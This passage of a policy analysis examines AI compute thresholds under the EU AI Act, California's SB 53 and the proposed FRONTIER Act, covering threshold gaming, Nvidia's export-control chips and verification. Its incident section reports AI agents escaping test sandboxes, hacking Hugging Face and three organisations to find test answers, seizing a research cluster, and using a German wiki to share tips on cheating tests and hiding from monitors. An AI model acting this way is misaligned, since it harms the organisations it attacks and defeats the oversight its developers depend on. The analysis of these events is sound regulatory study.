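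Gaming is a poor explanation here, even though a developer gaming the threshold would want this result, since a model below 10^26 is not a frontier model under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. Anthropic volunteered a figure that developers usually keep secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing it put the company at a competitive disadvantage. Since June, Anthropic has also argued for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, which McCandlish expects would affect it more than most of its rivals. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. If that is right, the models fell below the threshold because it is out of date.

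McCandlish also blames the threshold for a gap in disclosure rules that appeared in July 2026, when two models OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that no rule required OpenAI to disclose the incident and that it did so voluntarily.

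It is unclear whether compute was the reason. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, which may refer to the harm done. OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, which suggests it saw the problem as being that the models were unreleased. None of these accounts suggests OpenAI limited the models' compute to avoid the law.

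DeepSeek-V4-Pro looks the most suspicious, because its pre-training compute is only 3% below the EU threshold. But one such model is weak evidence of gaming. If 50 models were spread evenly (on a logarithmic scale) between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, there would be a 28% chance of at least one landing that close below the threshold by accident. DeepSeek also published the parameter and token counts needed to calculate the model's compute.

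### Lobbying over the line

Companies have openly tried to change the thresholds. A California Assembly analysis lists several ways legislators narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns. They excluded models below the compute threshold, dropped independent audits, and raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million. OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

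In Europe, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, asks for a threshold above 10^25. It also objects to counting the compute used to generate synthetic training text, arguing that developers cannot work out how much of that compute went into the text they finally used.

This is a dispute over the limit and the definition, like the one over how much extra CO2 heavy cars could emit. A company that wins such a dispute doesn't need to game the number afterwards.

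### Why there would be little evidence anyway

The rules have not been in force for long. The US executive order lasted less than 15 months. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to LexBlog, and the European Commission could not enforce the EU's duties until August.

Outsiders also have very little data. Monitoring reports and fuel records helped researchers catch the HFC-23 plants and the carmakers, but training compute has no comparable public record. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU nor the revoked US order had an independent technical way to check the figures developers reported.

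Specialists disagree about whether any model exceeds the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* states that no current model reaches it and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above the current generation. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used more than four times the threshold, but McCandlish says that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses.

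Epoch AI's "confident" compute estimates can be wrong by a factor of three, while a developer might need to cut its compute by only a few percent to avoid the threshold. With errors this large, researchers could not detect a cluster of models just below the threshold, which is the pattern they would look for under an emissions reporting rule. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has gamed the thresholds.

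### Nvidia's chips for China

The best-documented case of a company designing around a compute metric concerns the chips themselves. In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a licence to export certain AI chips to China. The rule applied to chips that met both of these conditions:

trillions of operations per second × bits per operation ≥ 4,800

data transfer rate to other chips ≥ 600 gigabytes per second

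Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its transfer rate was exactly 600, so it met both conditions and needed a licence. About a month later, Reuters reported that Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a new chip, the A800. It had the same score but a transfer rate of 400, so it met only one condition and needed no licence. In 2023 Nvidia did the same with its newer H100, selling a version called the H800 with slower connections.

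Nvidia did this openly and legally. The slower connections hindered training when thousands of chips had to exchange data, but the chips did as much arithmetic as before. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest open models when it came out in December 2024. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

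In October 2023, the Bureau dropped the transfer-rate condition, so the A800 and H800 needed licences too. It also limited performance density to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips that each stayed under the processing-score limit. Performance density is roughly the processing score divided by the chip's area.

Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new rule, but this time it had to give up much more performance. The H20 had less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed, though it could move data to and from memory faster, which helps in running a finished model. The government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then agreed a few months later to let sales resume.

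The first rule failed because Nvidia could avoid it by altering the feature that was cheaper to change of the two it covered. The second made gaming more expensive, which is the approach the gaming-cost model supports. The regulator took a year to close the first gap, and by then Chinese companies had already bought the chips. Ansari notes that even with the better metric, the export controls provided no way to detect chips diverted through third countries or to stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power in the cloud.

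The episode is weaker evidence about training thresholds, because Nvidia had far more to gain than a developer does. Nvidia told investors in November 2023 that China and the other affected countries had supplied 20–25% of its data-centre revenue, whereas a developer whose model crosses a training threshold can still sell it. But a developer could hide a false compute figure more easily than Nvidia could hide a false transfer rate, because Nvidia publishes its chips' specifications and buyers can test them.

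### What a developer would lose and save

Training with less compute usually makes a model worse, which should discourage gaming, especially by developers whose models would have been far above the threshold. Under the scaling law from the previous section, with k = 0.05, cutting a training run from 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to 10^26 raises the avoidable loss by only 0.5%, while cutting one from 5 × 10^26 to 10^26 raises it by about 8%. So, as with emissions reporting, only those slightly above the threshold can get under it without much sacrifice. A developer that stayed just under the threshold while its rivals increased their compute fivefold a year would soon face the larger penalty.

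This assumes that training methods stay the same, but some techniques lower counted compute while preserving much of a model's capability. Judging by Anthropic's figures, a leading developer can stay below 10^26 with little or no sacrifice, even without trying to avoid the law. The prospect of losing capability is therefore a weaker deterrent to gaming the American threshold than it would be if capability depended on compute alone.

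The savings are also small, at least under SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish documents and report incidents. A company that has already written a framework for one model saves little by keeping the next one below the threshold. The fine for getting caught would also be small, at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

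Staying outside SB 53 doesn't protect a developer from other laws. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, claiming that the company's lack of safeguards led to it.

The EU's duties are heavier, so developers have more reason to avoid them. But contesting a classification doesn't postpone those duties, and according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold when it rules on the challenge.

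Stricter duties would give developers more reason to game compute thresholds. The recommendations in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include independent testing throughout training and deployment, and verified plans for shutting models down. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI said its own tighter security during training and evaluation had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." If a law imposed similar costs and delays only above a compute threshold, some developers might train slightly less capable models to stay below it. The few signs of gaming under today's light duties are therefore a poor guide to how developers would respond to heavier ones.

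### Which operations count

When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI. As later training has grown, legal definitions have expanded to include it.

SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The July 2026 text of a U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has almost the same definition. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Trahan released an updated version of the bill in November. By contrast, under the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the broader California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, a fine-tuned version of a covered model could itself be covered if the fine-tuning exceeded a compute threshold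 and cost more than $10 million.

The rules also differ on synthetic data, since the EU counts the compute used to generate it and the revoked US order did not. The difference can be large. Epoch AI reports that generating synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4, which relied on it unusually heavily, used about 25% of the pre-training compute budget.

A broader definition makes the total more complete, but it still counts every operation as equally useful. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-high, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o by adding less than 10% to its training compute. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%. Part of the gain came from letting the model think for longer when answering, which training compute doesn't include.

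Counting more stages of development also requires more estimates. A developer can calculate pre-training compute from two numbers, but it needs detailed records to add up the compute used over years of fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. This leaves more room for judgement, and auditors of offset projects did badly when they had to use theirs.

### Checking the figures

Cloud providers already record what a regulator would need for a basic check. Ansari explains that their billing systems track the type of chip, the hours used and the power drawn, and rates this kind of monitoring as ready to use. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* notes that the EU guidelines allow two ways of estimating compute, one based on the model's design and the other on the hardware. A regulator could compare the two estimates.

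Suppose a developer calculates from its model's parameters and tokens that training took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and its cloud bill shows that it used 10,000 chips for 30 days. As in the earlier example, those chips would reach the EU threshold if they ran at 40% of full speed. The developer's figure implies 31%, which is plausible, but so is 40%. If the developer had reported 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the implied speed would be only about 10%, and the regulator would have good reason to investigate. Hardware records can therefore expose a large understatement, but they can't show whether a developer that reports a figure just under the threshold actually crossed it.

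One provider's records also omit any work a customer does with another provider or in-house. Ansari cites software that identified AI training jobs with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to disguise their work. Electricity use can reveal a large cluster of chips, but not whether the cluster is training a model or forecasting the weather.

A meter on the chip would be the closest equivalent to the fuel meters in European cars. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak protection against determined tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough.

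Access to records is a more immediate problem. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties only on developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have imposed them on compute providers and auditors. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor verify the disclosures. They aim to slow AI research, but the same records could help regulators check training compute. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that such an auditor would be more reliable if the developer neither chose nor paid it.

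## Do compute thresholds bring real scrutiny or false assurance?

Even if every developer counts its operations honestly, a compute threshold makes AI safer only if something useful happens to the models above it. The best-known essays for and against thresholds date from 2024, before the EU and state duties applied, so they are mostly about how good the count is. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence of what happens to models above the threshold.

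### Objections and replies

Critics object that training compute is too loosely tied to harm. Cohere compares compute thresholds with the birth weight below which doctors consider a baby at risk, and with limits on the risk of aircraft hitting obstacles near airports. In those two cases, the number has a direct and well-studied link to the harm, whereas compute has to predict capability, which then has to predict harm.

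Cohere argues that the first of these links is weak because some small models outperform much larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. Aya 23 would use as much compute as BLOOM if its developers trained it on 22 times as much text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a better example because it outperforms GPT-4, an older model, and used far less compute.

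Heim and Koessler reply that compute only has to work as a first filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes a second stage, in which regulators would have every model above the threshold tested for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and would restrict only the models that proved dangerous. If a whole generation of models proved harmless, regulators could raise the threshold. The essay defends thresholds only for risks that the next models may bring, and accepts that thresholds do little about present harms such as racial bias.

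That is a good answer to the complaint about harmless large models, since the mistake leads only to an unnecessary test, but it is weaker for risky small ones. Transformer relied on the fact that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so a new danger would probably appear above the threshold first. This reasoning was sound in 2024 but is harder to defend now that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has said that some Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier.

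In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, the policy analyst Dean Ball describes a dilemma for regulators. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually comes to cover start-ups, so regulators have to raise it. But developers learn to get the same capability from less compute, so the higher threshold exempts models as capable as those the old one covered. Ball notes that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks.

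The seriousness of the dilemma depends on the law's purpose. If a threshold is meant to spot new dangers when they first appear, lawmakers can raise it as frontier models use more compute. Transformer defends only this use. If lawmakers want to control a dangerous ability in any model that has it, Ball is right that no fixed threshold will work for long.

Ball also argues that new methods make thresholds obsolete. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, would probably have fallen outside SB 1047, a bill written to cover the next generation of models. Transformer suggests counting more kinds of compute, or covering any model that performs as well as those above the threshold, which it admits is "a bit of a fudge." Regulators couldn't test a model's performance until it was finished, so they would lose the early warning that makes compute thresholds attractive.

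Ball's last worry is that developers will split training between data centres. If a developer divided a run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP equally among four sites, each would perform 6 × 10^24, so a rule requiring data centres to identify customers buying more than 10^25 would miss the whole run. The developer's own duties wouldn't change, because the AI Act's threshold applies to the total. Splitting the run would only make it easier to lie about that total. Transformer doubts that a company would spend hundreds of millions on a model and then risk lying to the government about it. This is not very reassuring, because Volkswagen took a similar risk with its diesel engines.

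Defenders of thresholds also ask what critics would use instead. According to Transformer, testing every new model for dangerous abilities would ruin many start-ups. Ball would rather not regulate models at all, and wants governments to prepare for an AI industry they can't control. But Ball thinks thresholds are fine for getting the few largest companies to tell the government about their plans. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much should depend on thresholds.

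### The agents that left their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got out, broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test, and separately took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. Agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private test data into a public dataset. Sol had apparently already been released, since Fortune (2026) reported that only one of the two models was unreleased.

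The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that, across six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and left a connection open. Anthropic regards this as closer to an operational failure than to model misalignment. Still, the oldest of the three models involved, Opus 4.7, continued after recognising that its target was real.

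In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). That month, OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had taken over a little-used German programming wiki. The agents had used it for about two months to swap tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

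| Incident | Models | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | An unreleased OpenAI model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July |
| Three organisations | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| German wiki | OpenAI agents | Outside researchers and Reuters exposed it; OpenAI staff had known for weeks |

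No regulator discovered any of the three, and all of them began before 2 August, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties. We can learn from them what developers do when the duties apply but nobody can fine them yet, but little about how the Act works with enforcement.

### Did the AI Act apply?

Neither company has published the training compute of these models. OpenAI's research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-4 had already passed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2023, so the OpenAI models very probably passed it too. It is much less clear whether the Claude models passed the American threshold, since McCandlish says that most of this year's did not.

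The legal dispute is over whether the Act applies to a model before it reaches the market, not over compute. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as quoted by Technology's Legal Edge, leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market." Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) also cites Article 2(8), which excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that experts don't agree on how it applies to models still in testing.

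The Commission told Soares that providers' duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement," which would include tests before release. The law firm Weil reads the rules more narrowly and advises that models used only inside a company are generally outside the Act. It makes exceptions for internal use that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights, which counts as placing a model on the market. Both exceptions also appear in the Commission's guidelines, as summarised in Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope.

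The answer may differ by model. An exemption for research *before* marketing hardly fits GPT-5.6 Sol if it was on the market in July, though its part in the hack was smaller. Anthropic doesn't say whether Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were on the market when it tested them.

OpenAI's research model is the hardest case because OpenAI never planned to sell it. The Commission treats all versions from one large pre-training run as a single model. If the research model and Sol came from the same run, the Commission could argue that the research model was already on the market and therefore falls under the Act. OpenAI doesn't say whether they came from the same run. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports another possible argument, which people familiar with the matter suggested to Bloomberg, that the breach would be OpenAI's failure to assess risk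 properly during internal research.

In a smaller case, the Commission may already have treated the Act as covering at least some incidents during testing. According to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report in May, when models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Act can only have required that report if it covers such incidents.

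### What the duties have produced

The EU's duties have led to a lot of contact between companies and regulators, but no known penalty. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office, which enforces these rules, has been receiving information and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since 2025. The Commission calls these dialogues its first tool of choice. The document doesn't give the number of models that providers have notified the Commission about, but it does report that most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary code of practice on meeting the safety duties.

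On 1 September the Commission announced that it had sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. The two companies had voluntarily shared documents that the AI Office found insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

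Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the two companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

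OpenAI has filed at least one incident report, about the German wiki. The Act requires reports "without undue delay," and the code of practice sets firmer deadlines, such as five days for cybersecurity breaches. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission won't reveal when this report arrived. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI met any deadline or filed only after Reuters exposed the incident.

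Even so, the report is the best sign so far that a legal duty achieves something. The Commission, backed by a law, received a report, whereas two members of the US Congress had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack to ask about similar incidents, and one of them says the company refused to answer.

California's SB 53 has at least given outsiders something to check. OpenAI's published safety framework calls for special safeguards on models with a high cybersecurity risk. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without them, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted the wording was "ambiguous." The Midas Project could not have made the accusation if OpenAI had published nothing. But a published promise only weakly constrains a company if the company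 can settle such disputes by clarifying what it meant afterward.

### Four ways to be falsely reassured

Critics most often warn that people might assume a model is safe because it falls below the threshold, but this danger has the least evidence behind it. There is no known case of a regulator, customer or developer skipping a precaution because a model had too little training compute. False assurance is also probably less likely here than with carbon offsets. A buyer of a bad credit receives a certificate for a tonne of CO2 and may emit a tonne more because of it, but nobody issues a safety certificate to a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The risk could grow if companies advertised that their models were below the threshold, or if insurers asked about it.

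For models above the threshold, people might take documents as proof that a model is safe. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations even though both companies had signed the code of practice, which commits them to measures against this kind of failure. Signing therefore didn't guarantee safe testing, though there might have been more incidents without it.

An outside review can give the same false comfort. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Nolan reports that OpenAI set the terms, limited the review to roughly the week of the breach and gave the researchers only a few days in its offices. The review did not cover a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after that week. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, told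 Nolan that such groups depend on the companies for access and want to stay on good terms with them. Gujarat's auditors and the verifiers of offset projects had a similar conflict of interest, though theirs came from being paid by the companies. No threshold required OpenAI's review, but a law that requires audits and lets developers choose the auditor would create the same problem.

A third danger is that companies file reports that regulators don't have the staff to read. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each company that received questions in September, and the number of models above the threshold is growing quickly. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office needs more resources and technical expertise.

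However, there is no direct evidence that reports are going unread. Someone at the AI Office read the companies' voluntary documents closely enough to reject them, and a Commission spokesperson said incident reports are "not just a tick-box." Anthropic's review suggests that access matters more than staff numbers. At ten minutes per test run, 36 people working 40-hour weeks would have needed about 16 weeks to read all 141,006, but Anthropic identified its three incidents by the second day. A regulator with the same records and good search tools might have done the same, but it would first have had to know the records were worth requesting.

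The last danger, for which there is strong evidence, is that the duties miss the stage when the harm occurs. All the known break-ins happened during tests, when the companies had switched off or never installed the protections they give to customers. OpenAI later found that its agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Its system for monitoring the agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, but nobody had turned it on for these tests.

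A law built around the market encourages companies to put their protections at the point of release. Its strongest penalty, withdrawing a model from sale, has no effect on one that was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the offending model and moved to another.

These tests are also the kind of scrutiny that defenders want thresholds to trigger. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have run them without any law, so the Act didn't cause the break-ins. But if thresholds lead more developers to test dangerous abilities, the tests need their own rules.

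The closest thing to evidence that anyone relaxed because the duties existed is a remark from September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for AI developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Asked about this, a Commission spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. That sounds like a regulator citing its existing rules as a reason not to do more, but the EU had not dropped the idea. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised the same month to bring the leading companies together to discuss the pace of development. The spokesperson was also defending the whole Act, not just the compute threshold.

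American officials have less reason for false confidence, because few people believe that the state laws cover such events. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events", so he wants legislators to expand them.

### What would show that thresholds help

Economists could compare plants inside the EU carbon market with similar plants outside it. Researchers have no such comparison group for frontier AI, because nearly every leading developer wants to sell in Europe and so falls under the EU AI Act.

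Comparing incidents before and after 2 August 2026, when the Commission's new powers took effect, would be misleading. After the July hack, OpenAI paused some of its training, tightened its security and extended its monitoring to more tests. Any fall in incidents since August could easily come from those changes instead.

Researchers could instead compare models just above 10^25 FLOP with models just below it, which should be about equally capable. But serious incidents are rare, so the comparison would need a large sample. If 10% of models below the line had a serious incident and the duties halved that rate above it, researchers would need more than 400 models on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In mid-2025, Epoch AI knew of only 33 models above the line, including those far above it.

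Whether companies report their incidents is easier to measure. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works with two lists of incidents:

total incidents ≈ R × O ÷ B

R is the number of incidents that providers report to the Commission, O is the number that outsiders discover, and B is the number on both lists. If providers report 14, outsiders discover 10, and 7 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20. Providers would then have reported about 70% of all incidents, and three would be on neither list.

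The method fails if companies report incidents only after outsiders expose them. If they reported every exposed incident and nothing else, the formula would put the reporting rate at 100%. Only reports that arrive before any publicity should count, so the Commission would have to release the dates it now withholds. If the Commission regularly learned of serious incidents before the public did, and made developers fix the cause, that would be good evidence that the duties work.

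That still wouldn't show whether the threshold selects the right models. To find out, regulators would have to test a large sample of the models below it. In the earlier screening example, two of the 170 models that the threshold doesn't flag are dangerous. Testing 20 of the 170 at random would have a 22% chance of finding at least one of them. Testing half would raise the chance to 75%.

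## How can crude thresholds be revised or backed up?

Regulators fixed early faults in carbon rules when they were able to change the rules. The Market Stability Reserve adjusts the EU's supply of allowances by formula, and the EU eventually replaced its laboratory test for cars. Compute thresholds probably need revising more often than either of these rules, because the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year while better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

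### Europe's power to move the line

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by delegated act, which lets it amend details of a law without reopening the whole law. *Article 51* of the Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency".

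Those two developments bring back Dean Ball's dilemma, since cheaper computing is a reason to raise the threshold and better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

The two approaches soon lead to very different thresholds. Suppose the threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP and the Commission wants to keep it at a fixed fraction of the largest training run. If that run grows fivefold each year, the threshold should be 25 times higher after two years, at 2.5 × 10^26. Suppose instead that the Commission wants to keep catching one particular ability, and better methods cut the compute needed for it to a third each year. The threshold should then be a ninth as high after two years, at about 1.1 × 10^24. The Commission has to decide which of these it wants before it can choose a number.

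The phrase "state of the art" supports the first approach, but even that approach doesn't clearly require a much higher threshold. Anthropic's McCandlish said that some Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier. If so, a European threshold of 10^26 would miss models that were state of the art.

France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). They had a point that the current threshold captures some weak models, since it includes Mistral Large, a 2024 model from the French company Mistral. But raising it to 10^26 would have cut Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above the threshold from 33 to two. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and other experts supported revising the threshold while also giving providers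 a way to rebut the classification.

The Act already allows a rebuttal, though only "exceptionally", and the provider has to prove its case. An easier rebuttal would make a low threshold more tolerable, because companies with harmless models would ask for exemptions themselves. But someone has to judge the requests, and the unit that evaluates models has only 36 people.

The Commission planned to brief member states on a revision in September 2025. In February 2026, its internal list of priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, despite pressure from experts and governments. The threshold was still 10^25 in the Act as amended up to 27 July, days before enforcement began, and the Commission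 does not appear to have changed it since.

### Designating models one at a time

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. This would be the obvious way to deal with an efficient but dangerous model. However, the Commission does not appear to have announced any designation based on capability.

*EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the same internal list had also "de-prioritized" writing better criteria for such decisions. LexisNexis notes that this may not rule out adopting them in 2026. Meanwhile, the Commission could use the criteria already in an annex to the Act.

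A mistaken designation would be slow to undo. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must then give new reasons that have arisen since the decision, so it could not just repeat that the Commission had been wrong. This protects the AI Office from repeated appeals, but it also gives officials a reason to hesitate over doubtful cases.

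The same article requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Such a list would help outsiders look for strong models that the threshold had missed. The AI Office can also look for them by questioning companies. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

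### The FRONTIER Act

The main American proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would combine a compute threshold with tests of a company's revenue and spending. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, with four co-sponsors from both parties.

The bill is not law, and in early September it was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). One co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to take it up that month and to add language on containing models after the Hugging Face hack (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Committee approval would not guarantee a floor vote. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this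 Summer*). Trahan released an updated version in November, so the July provisions described here may have changed.

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives has three tiers. A company falls into one only if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

| Tier | Further test, over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Transparency reports on new models; reports of serious incidents |
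| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Published safety framework; yearly outside audit; registration |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. The lowest tier has no minimum revenue, so a start-up with no customers would still have to report a serious incident involving a model above the threshold.

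That start-up could stay in the lowest tier no matter how much it spent, because the higher tiers also require revenue. A company that spent $20 billion over three years and earned $40 million would need neither a safety framework nor an audit.

Even at the largest companies, the duties apply only to models above the threshold. If a very large developer trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and five with 8 × 10^25, its safety framework needs to cover only the first. A loss of control over any of the other five would not count as a "critical safety incident", because the bill's definition covers only frontier models.

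For models above the threshold, the bill would close some gaps that the summer's break-ins exposed. A developer would have to report a loss of control even if it caused no harm, and large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes an emergency power to suspend or restrict a model, even inside the company, if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could not use this power on a model below 10^26, so it would not help with a dangerous model that the threshold misses.

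The licensed verifiers would improve on the auditors of offset projects. A developer would still hire its own verifier, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. But the verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and it could lose its licence if models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected. It could defend itself by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, so it would have a strong reason to document any problems it found.

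### A threshold that can only rise

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and publish the conclusions. The Under Secretary could raise any of the thresholds but not lower them.

Trahan's summary gives no reason for this restriction. The most likely reason is to protect smaller companies as training gets cheaper. If a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million today and the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost $25 million in four years, and many more companies will be able to afford it. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider training costs, inflation, and advances in hardware and algorithms. A one-way power also gives companies below the threshold some certainty, since only Congress could lower it to cover them.

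The case for relief is weaker than it looks, because the lowest tier has the lightest duties and the revenue and spending tests already keep small companies out of the others. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), co-sponsor Scott Franklin praised the bill for tying coverage to large investments in research and development so that smaller innovators could avoid "unnecessary federal red tape." They already avoid the audits and safety frameworks, whatever happens to the compute threshold.

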